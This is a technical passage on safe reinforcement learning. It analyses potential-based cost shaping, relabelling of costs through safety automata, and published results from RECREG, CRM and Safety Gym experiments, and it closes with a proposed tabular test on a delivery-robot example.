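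The worst-margin critic in ACQL has the corresponding problem with minima. Suppose the robot's safety margin is 0.4 at the puddle and the designer subtracts the shaping charge of 0.5 for getting wet. The worst margin of the trip is then at most −0.1, so a filter with a limit of 0 treats the trip as unsafe even if the robot dries its wheels straight afterwards. Such critics should receive the original costs or margins. An agent with two critics, like Goodall and Belardinelli's, can still shape the cost for the critic that sums costs and trains the backup policy.

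### Potentials that change during training

The derivation assumed one fixed potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) also states the classical guarantee for potentials that do not vary with time. Quint and colleagues learn a potential that changes as the policy improves, but only between episodes, so the potentials within each episode still cancel.

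If a potential changes during an episode, each step has to subtract the value that the previous step added. Suppose the robot gets wet when the wet potential Φ is 0.5, and an update then lowers it to 0.3. If drying subtracts only 0.3, a safe delivery ends with a cost of 0.2. The total returns to 0 if the next step after the update adds 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and drying then subtracts 0.3. Müller and Kudenko note that potentials that change over time leave the optimal policy unchanged, and Jenner and colleagues derive the same result in their framework.

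With a budget, the start term matters again, and it now changes during training. For the robot, the version of the learned potential that counts violation-free episodes as 0 assigns the dry state a value of about 0.36 times the current violation rate. If the budget of 0.1 is left uncorrected, the robot is allowed a violation rate r of 0.1 + 0.36r, which makes r about 0.16. Because the added term grows with the violation rate, a riskier policy gets a looser limit. The designer has to recompute the correction after every update or set λ from real violations.

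Changing the potential also makes the critic's estimates outdated. When the wet potential drops from 0.5 to 0.3, the correct shaped value of every action in the wet state rises by 0.2. A filter that adds the new potential to an old estimate would rate the carpet at 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 instead of 1. In a table, the agent can fix this at once by adding the old potential to each entry and subtracting the new one. A network has no separate entries to adjust, so if the potential changes often, the network's training targets keep changing as it learns.

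### Starting the critic at the potential

As the previous section noted, shaping in a table amounts to keeping the original cost and starting each entry at Φ(s, q). Müller and Kudenko credit this result to Wiewiora, who published it in 2003. To see why it holds, let Q′ be the shaped estimate and define Q = Q′ + Φ. The error that drives each update is

c + γΦ(z′) − Φ(z) + γQ′(z′, a′) − Q′(z, a) = c + γQ(z′, a′) − Q(z, a)

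The right-hand side is the ordinary error for the original cost. The two learners therefore make the same updates when given the same experience, and they choose the same actions if their choices depend only on differences between action values in the same state.

For a fixed potential, changing the starting values is simpler than shaping the cost. The cost keeps its true scale, so the budget needs no correction, the filter can use its ordinary threshold, and there is no shaping discount to set incorrectly. This method does not solve the problem that undiscounted critics have in safe loops.

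The equivalence also limits what shaping can achieve, because a starting guess loses influence as data arrives. Methods that learn from complete episode returns gain even less, because shaping lowers the total cost of every possible future from a given product state by the same Φ, which doesn't help them compare actions. The benefit comes from using critics that learn from their own estimates for the next state.

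A good potential does not ensure fast learning either, because learning speed also depends on the entries' starting values. Müller and Kudenko used the optimal value function, the best possible potential, in a 25×25 grid world where an agent had to reach the opposite corner. With this potential, optimal actions have a shaped reward of exactly 0 and all others have a negative one. Agents whose entries started at 1 or −1 still failed to converge within 100,000 steps. At 1, the agent had to try every action before it could tell which was best. At −1, the first action it tried looked good even if it was poor, so the agent repeated it. Starting the entries at 0 led to fast convergence, but they took many more steps to settle. Starting them at 0.01 also fixed that.

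It is hard to give a neural network a chosen output for every input before training. One way around this is to leave the potential outside the network and define the critic as

Q_c(s, q, a) = f(s, q, a) + Φ(s, q)

where f is the network's output, which starts near 0. Training Q_c on the original cost gives f the same one-step errors as training it on the shaped cost, provided the potential is zero at the end of an episode. The sum stays on the true scale, so filters and budgets can use it directly. However, if Φ changes, the critic's estimates jump with it.

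### Could a failed check explain the RECREG result?

RECREG is the shielding method of Goodall and Belardinelli. When they shaped its cost with a value-iteration potential, it converged to a suboptimal policy. A penalty-based learner with the same shaping collapsed to a safe policy that earned no reward. A potential based on the path back to the automaton's starting state helped both methods.

They attribute the collapse to the difficulty of tuning penalties, since small changes in the cost can upset the balance between reward and safety. But correct shaping cannot upset that balance in the long run, because subtracting λ times a potential term from the reward is also potential shaping, with potential −λΦ, and so leaves the best policy for each λ unchanged. The collapse therefore occurred either because one of the conditions failed or because the agent had not finished learning.

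RECREG may have a discount mismatch. The published formula for the shaped cost contains a plain γ, while the backup policy's critic uses a factor of 1 until a violation. If the code used the γ of 0.95 or 0.99 listed for the experiments, shaping would have reduced the backup policy's cost for staying near danger. However, this would affect both potentials. The one based on the path back to the start rises by at least 1 as soon as the rule becomes active, so it could reduce the cost of lingering just as much, yet it worked. The mismatch is therefore a weak explanation on its own. It explains the collapse of the penalty-based learner even less well if that learner used the same ordinary discount throughout.

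The potential of the automaton's starting state distinguishes the two cases better. It is zero for the path back to the start and positive for value iteration. With γ below 1, a positive value gives the penalty-based learner a bonus for every step on which the automaton stays in its starting state. For example, with a potential of 0.35 (the value for the robot's ten-step deadline at γ′ = 0.9), γ = 0.99 and the penalty of 10 listed for this grid world, the bonus is 10 × 0.01 × 0.35 = 0.035 per step. If the table starts at 0, the value of the first harmless action tried in a cell rises above those of the untried ones, and the agent tends to repeat that action instead of looking for the coloured cells that give a reward of 1. This is the same effect as the start at −1 in Müller and Kudenko's grid world, and it would produce a safe policy that collects no reward.

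This explanation is an inference from the formulas and settings, not a finding of Goodall and Belardinelli. Two further runs could test it. One would subtract the starting state's potential from all live states, which would remove the bonus without changing the differences between them. The other would train for much longer, since a bias from initial values should fade while a mismatched discount would keep distorting the policy.

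## What experiments show about learning speed and safety

In theory, relabelling and shaping both let a cost critic learn from fewer violations. The experiment that comes closest to testing this is an ablation of RECREG, which switched relabelling off and compared two ways of shaping the cost. Most of the other experiments relabel or shape task rewards, so their results apply to costs only by analogy.

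### RECREG without relabelling

Goodall and Belardinelli ran the ablation in a 15×15 grid world with ten random seeds. At each step, with probability 0.1, a random action replaces the one the agent chose. Entering a coloured cell earns a reward of 1 and sends the agent to a random starting cell, so the agent can earn many rewards in one 250-step episode. Some cells hold bombs, and an agent that enters one must stay there for one more step.

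Goodall and Belardinelli tested the model-free version of RECREG, with its shield and backup policy, and QL-λ, which is Q-learning with a fixed penalty, set to 10 per unit of cost in this grid. Without relabelling, both learners converged slowly. RECREG also had a low safety probability, which the researchers attribute to slower learning of the backup policy.

This agrees with the theory, but it does not show how much relabelling reduces the experience needed, because the paper reports the outcome only in words and learning curves, without numbers. The size of the automaton is also unclear. The ablation's description gives this rule 22 states, while the paper's list of environments gives it 4 and assigns the 22 states to the ten-step bomb rule from earlier sections. Relabelling would produce up to 21 updates per step with 22 states, and up to 3 with 4 states.

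They also appear to have switched relabelling on or off for the task policy and the backup policy together, so the ablation can't separate the benefit of relabelled costs from that of relabelled rewards. It also can't separate the benefit of relabelling from that of doing more updates per step. A learner could also do more updates by replaying old transitions, without using the automaton.

The effect of shaping depended on the potential. The value-iteration potential led RECREG to a suboptimal policy and QL-λ to one that earned no reward, while the potential based on the path back to the starting state helped both. With the second potential, RECREG learned more stably and converged to the best policy, and QL-λ improved in both safety and reward. These runs cover one grid and one rule, and Goodall and Belardinelli describe no runs that shaped the cost without relabelling, so the results do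 not show whether shaping can replace relabelling or only add to it.

### The same grid under three rules

Their main experiments allow a rougher comparison. All the Q-learning methods, including RECREG and QL-λ, used relabelling. The listed settings for PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag, two policy-gradient methods with an adjusted multiplier, do not include it. TRPO is a forerunner of PPO that also limits the size of each policy update. The table gives the average return and the percentage of safe episodes under three rules in the same grid.

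| Rule | Live states | RECREG, model-free | QL-λ | PPO-Lag | TRPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter a bomb cell | 1 | 21.4, 98.0% | 20.5, 87.7% | 21.4, 93.8% | 21.3, 97.5% |
| After entering a bomb cell, stay one more step | 3 | 22.0, 97.8% | 22.7, 94.9% | 22.7, 94.2% | 23.3, 85.3% |
| After entering a bomb cell, complete two steps in another kind of cell within ten steps | 21 | 26.5, 97.9% | 22.4, 94.7% | 19.1, 96.8% | 21.3, 97.9% |

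The first rule has only one live state, so relabelling cannot help, and RECREG and TRPO-Lag perform almost equally. Under the ten-step rule, the two are equally safe, but RECREG gets about 25% more reward. This is what we would expect if relabelling helped more as the number of live states grew.

However, QL-λ also relabels, and under the ten-step rule it was less safe than both policy-gradient methods. RECREG's advantage may therefore come from its shield and separate backup policy. The rules also differ in how much reward they allow, so comparing rows does not separate the effect of the automaton's size from that of the task.

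The required safety probability for this grid is 99% in the results tables but 97.5% in the list of environments. Under each of the three rules, model-free RECREG reaches 97.5% but not 99%, so whether it meets the requirement depends on which figure is correct.

In the small Pacman game, where the safety automaton has only one live state, model-free RECREG was safe in only 89.4% of episodes, below the required 99%. The model-based version was safe in 98.4%, but its average return was 0.06 out of 1. Relabelling cannot make up for missing experience in a large environment when the automaton has no other live state to relabel for.

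### Relabelling rewards for two objectives

Aronis and colleagues varied only the relabelling step of the algorithm, but they relabelled rewards rather than costs. Their test environment is a deterministic 5×5 grid with two buttons, A and B. One objective rewards the sequence A, B, B and the other rewards B, A, A. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, with episodes of at most 200 steps and an evaluation every 1,000 steps. They report 30 seeds in the main text but describe the learning curves as averages of five runs in the appendix. They obtained the correct set of trade-offs from a planner with knowledge of the environment.

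In the simplest task, either sequence ends the episode, so there are only two optimal policies. Pareto Q-learning had found both by the first evaluation with relabelling, but took a few evaluations without it. The gap widened when the agent could complete both sequences once, because the joint machine then has twice as many states.

Relabelling made the clearest difference when the agent could complete A, B, B once and repeat B, A, A forever. The best trade-offs differ in how often the agent completes the repeatable sequence before it turns to the other one. The agent found all of these trade-offs with relabelling, but only a couple without it. Without relabelling, it learned early to complete A, B, B immediately, and its estimate of the later rewards from that policy kept improving. Its estimates for the alternatives lagged behind, so they looked worse on both objectives and the algorithm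 discarded them.

A constrained agent could lose a policy it needs in the same way. The delivery robot reaches its optimum of 9.5 by mixing a reckless policy with a cautious one. If outdated estimates made the cautious policy look worse on both reward and cost, the robot would have nothing to mix with the reckless one.

Relabelling does not always give better final scores. When both sequences could repeat, it recovered the full set of trade-offs and gave a higher expected utility, which is an average over 50 ways of weighting the objectives. But the ordinary learner scored better on hypervolume, a measure of the range of trade-offs its policies cover. Aronis and colleagues attribute this to the 200-step limit, which cut episodes short although relabelling had tuned the policies for endless ones. They also set the reference point for hypervolume at −0.5 for each objective, but their explanation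 of a zero score in the simplest task works only if the reference point is 0.

Both learners took the same number of environment steps but used different amounts of computing time. In the task where the ordinary learner failed, relabelling made the runs take 4.6 times as long. The ordinary learner could have taken about 230,000 steps in that time instead of 50,000, and the experiments did not test whether that would have been enough. The number of steps matters more than computing time for a robot that damages real carpets, though the reverse may be true in a fast simulator.

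The deterministic grid also suits relabelling particularly well. Its moves involve no chance, so no unlucky next state can distort several entries at once.

### Older results for task rewards

The original tests of CRM, from 2020, covered a wider range of environments. In the office grid world, an agent had to learn four tasks, such as delivering coffee or patrolling four places, and each method was run in 60 independent trials. CRM quickly reached the optimal reward and far outperformed ordinary Q-learning on the product. When the agent had to learn only the hardest task, the gap was smaller, because it could no longer reuse experience across tasks. In a crafting game with ten tasks and rarer rewards, the gap was larger than in the office.

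All four office tasks have a safety rule that ends the episode if the agent breaks a decoration. The only penalty is the loss of later rewards, and the results report reward per step without counting broken decorations. The tests therefore show that relabelling speeds up learning in tasks with hazards, but not that the agent has fewer accidents while it learns.

CRM also worked with neural networks in a world of moving coloured balls, tested on ten maps with two trials each. It performed best both when learning ten tasks together and when learning one. Some of its advantage could come from extra training, because at each step its network trained on 32 stored transitions for every state of the reward machine, while the ordinary learner's network trained on 32 in total. With a six-state machine, CRM would train on 192 transitions per step.

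In the original tests, shaping with value-iteration potentials improved both CRM and ordinary Q-learning in the office, but with neural networks it lowered the performance of every method that learned the ten ball tasks together. RECREG later found that the same potential also slowed learning for costs, using tables rather than networks.

Later work on temporal-logic tasks also deals with rewards. Voloshin and colleagues relabelled them in 2023, as did Shao and Kwiatkowska, and Shah and colleagues shaped them in 2024 with cycle experience replay. These methods help an agent find out how to complete a task. A task learner sees more successes as it improves, whereas an agent trained with a cost critic sees fewer violations. Because of this difference, relabelling could matter even more for costs than for rewards, and experiments with rewards cannot test whether it does.

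Experiments that report only the agent's reward also provide little evidence about the accuracy of the estimates. An agent can choose the best action even if all its estimates are twice as large as they should be. But the same error in a critic would distort the output of a filter that compares risk with a threshold, or of a multiplier that relies on the critic.

### Giving the agent the automaton state

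Quint and colleagues trained PPO with a real cost and an adjusted multiplier on 12 Safety Gym tasks. In each task, one of two simulated robots has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box, at one of two difficulty levels. Only one of the two versions of the agent received the automaton state as an extra input, and neither relabelled its data. The table shows their results averaged over the 12 tasks, scaled so that PPO without a constraint equals 1.

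| Measure | With automaton state | Without | Tasks in which the automaton state helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return at the end of training | 0.40 | 0.38 | 7 of 12 |
| Violations at the end of training | 0.14 | 0.28 | 9 of 12 |
| Cost accumulated over all of training | 0.13 | 0.26 | 11 of 12 |

The automaton state halved the accumulated cost while the average return stayed about the same. In the easier pushing task, the cost fell from 0.54 to 0.06 for one robot and from 0.42 to 0.07 for the other, but both robots lost some return. These are large effects, but Quint and colleagues do not report the number of seeds or the spread between runs for these tasks.

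The paper reports that the version with the automaton state had higher return and lower cost than the version without it in 6 of 12 tasks. That count matches the paper's figures if cost means the total over training. If cost means violations at the end of training, the count is 4, and only 3 tasks qualify under both definitions. In two of the six tasks, both versions earned at most about 3% of unconstrained PPO's return, so neither had learned much of the task.

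The comparison also provides little evidence about the value of memory, which is the reason for using an automaton. The Safety Gym rule against touching hazards does not depend on history. The automaton reads only the rounded hazard signal, which the robot's sensors already provide, so its state mostly repeats the current reading in a more convenient form. The extra input may have helped because a network can learn more easily from one summary of danger than from many separate sensor readings. To separate this effect from that of memory, the designer could give both versions the rounded reading and only one a state that depends on earlier events.

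Their other experiments do use rules that need memory. One rule in the Atari games, for example, forbids moving in the same direction four times in a row. Adding the automaton state and a penalty reduced violations of this rule in Breakout from 13.6 to 0.45 per 100 steps. But the baseline had neither the state nor the penalty, so the penalty alone might explain much of the drop. In a test with a simulated running robot, the agent received the automaton state with a penalty of zero. Violations per episode hardly changed, at 80.6 compared with 82.8 in the baseline. This is unsurprising, because the agent had no reason to use the state when violations carried no penalty. Measuring the value of memory would require comparing agents with and without the state under the same nonzero penalty.

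In Safety Gym, Quint and colleagues also compared shaped and unshaped costs over a range of fixed penalties. The automaton state helped at every penalty. Shaping the cost gave more return for the same cost only at small penalties, where both return and cost were high.

The Atari results are also weak evidence for shaping. Quint and colleagues trained each agent for 10 million steps, used at least 15 pairs of training and evaluation seeds, and then chose the best setting for each of eight combinations of game and rule. The shaped cost won in three of the eight when they chose for the fewest violations, and in three when they chose for the highest reward. Some of those wins could be chance, because they chose each best setting from among five penalties, with either shaped or unshaped cost.

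### Violations on the way to a good policy

Faster learning matters in safe reinforcement learning mainly because the agent can commit fewer violations while it learns. Suppose the delivery robot picks its route at random during learning. An ordinary critic with a learning rate of 0.1 needs 22 wet crossings before its estimate for the carpet with wet wheels passes 0.9. Wet crossings occur in one delivery out of ten, so the robot makes about 220 deliveries and ruins 22 carpets. A relabelling critic can also learn from dry crossings, so it needs only 44 deliveries, in which the robot ruins about four carpets.

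The number of steps until the agent finds a good policy doesn't measure how often it breaks the rule during training. If relabelling also speeds up the reward critic, the robot may discover early that the carpet route gives a reward of 10, and take it more often before the multiplier λ has risen far enough. It would then learn faster but break the rule more often at first. Whether this happens depends on how quickly the cost critic learns and λ rises.

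The published results rarely give the number of violations during training. For the grid worlds, Goodall and Belardinelli average the safety probabilities in their tables over the last 100 training episodes of each run, so earlier violations appear only in the learning curves. Quint and colleagues report accumulated cost, which is a more useful measure for an agent that learns in the real world, but their figure comes from the experiment without relabelling.

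A filter can prevent violations during training, but the agent may learn nothing about avoiding them. Quint and colleagues trained Atari agents with a filter that blocked every violation, then removed it for the evaluation. The table gives violations per 100 steps for the rule against four moves in the same direction.

| Game | Ordinary agent | Trained with the filter, evaluated without it |
|---|---|---|
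| Breakout | 13.6 | 0.09 |
| Seaquest | 9.7 | 8.3 |
| Space Invaders | 10.9 | 14.6 |

Only the Breakout agent kept following the rule after the filter was removed. In the other two games, filtered training had at best a small effect. A filtered agent never violates the rule, so an ordinary cost critic would have no violations to learn from. A relabelling critic could still construct them from harmless moves, because a move to the left would be a violation if the automaton had already counted three. This suggests combining relabelling with a filter during training, but these experiments did not test that combination.

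### From tables to neural networks

The evidence that relabelling speeds up learning is strongest when values are stored in tables. Two studies of rewards and the RECREG ablation support this in grid worlds of different sizes. With neural networks, the supporting evidence concerns rewards and comes from the ball world, where CRM also did more training per step. The ACQL experiments were less favourable. In them, an earlier method that used both relabelling and shaping mostly failed on simulated robots, even without obstacles, though the experiments did not test the two techniques separately.

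The deep version of RECREG succeeded without relabelling or shaping. In Seaquest, under the 30-step surfacing rule, Goodall and Belardinelli compared it with two other agents built on DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and trains on play simulated with that model. They ran all three agents with five seeds.

| Agent | Return | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 without a constraint | 2,440 | 0.00179 |
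| DreamerV3 with an adjusted multiplier | 580 | 0.00019 |
| Deep RECREG | 2,700 | 0.00025 |

Deep RECREG broke the rule about one seventh as often as the unconstrained agent and earned at least as much reward. Agents that learn from imagined play already get many training examples from each real step, so relabelling may help them less than it helps ordinary Q-learning.

The agent with the multiplier was slightly safer than deep RECREG but earned less than a quarter as much reward. Better cost estimates might have helped it, but so might a different cost limit or a multiplier that adjusted more slowly. No experiment in this section isolates the effect of relabelling costs while an agent adjusts its multiplier. The gain in learning speed for the method developed in earlier sections is therefore a prediction from theory and related tests.

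### A test of relabelled and shaped costs

A small version of the missing experiment needs only lookup tables and a longer version of the robot's floor. A corridor of 20 cells between the first two places (the puddle and the stretch of bare floor) and the fork would make a delivery take 23 steps, without changing the rewards, the budget of 0.1 or the optimum of 9.5. The extra length matters because in a three-step delivery an ordinary critic has to pass the risk back only a short way, so shaping has little to speed up.

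Five versions of the agent are enough:

| Version | Relabels costs | Shapes costs | Cost updates per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | no | 1 |
| Relabelling | yes | no | 2 |
| Shaping | no | yes | 1 |
| Both | yes | yes | 2 |
| Extra replay | no | no | 2 (one new transition and one stored) |

The extra-replay version does as many updates as the relabelling version but does not use the automaton to create new ones. If the two learn equally fast, the benefit comes from the extra updates rather than from relabelling.

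All five versions should use the same reward critic, without relabelling, and the same soft policy, exploration schedule and learning rates. Each should set λ from real violations. Thirty seeds with 10,000 deliveries each would give every version 230,000 environment steps per seed. For each seed, the agent should get wet in the same deliveries in every version, which removes one source of chance from the comparison.

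Three measurements matter:

- **Excess violations.** Once a version uses its full budget, it ruins about 100 carpets per 1,000 deliveries however well it has learned. The informative number is how many carpets it ruins in real deliveries beyond that allowance before it settles.
- **Reward within the budget.** The average reward of the settled policy should be close to 9.5, with a real violation rate close to 0.1. A version that never breaks the rule, because it takes the mat whenever its wheels are wet, would earn at most 9.
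- **Critic error at the start.** The true risk at (start, q0) is 0.2 times the probability that the current policy takes the carpet when wet. The designer can calculate this exactly at any time and subtract it from the critic's estimate. With the graph-distance potential, Φ is 0 at the start, so the shaped estimate needs no correction there.

The theory predicts that the critic learns about five times faster with relabelling. When updates follow the order of travel, each delivery that updates the wet corridor entries moves the estimated risk back one cell. An ordinary critic updates these entries only when the robot is wet, so the first trace of risk takes about 100 deliveries to cross 20 cells. With relabelling, every delivery updates them, so it takes about 20.

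Shaping could do well by luck in this test. It in effect starts the risk estimate for a wet robot at 0.5. Because the robot gets wet in a fifth of deliveries, the estimate for the start of a delivery soon moves to about 0.1, which is the true risk at the optimum. A second set of runs should therefore raise the chance of getting wet to 0.4. The shaped critic's early estimate would then be about 0.2, while the true risk at the optimum would still be 0.1. The best reward would fall to 8.5.

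A third set of runs should replace the wet-floor rule with "never enter carpet". This rule has one live state, so relabelling should change nothing. Any difference between the ordinary and relabelling versions would indicate an error in the code. If relabelling reduces the critic's error under the wet-floor rule but not the number of excess violations, the next runs should vary the multiplier's step size, because λ may be reacting too slowly for the better estimates to matter.
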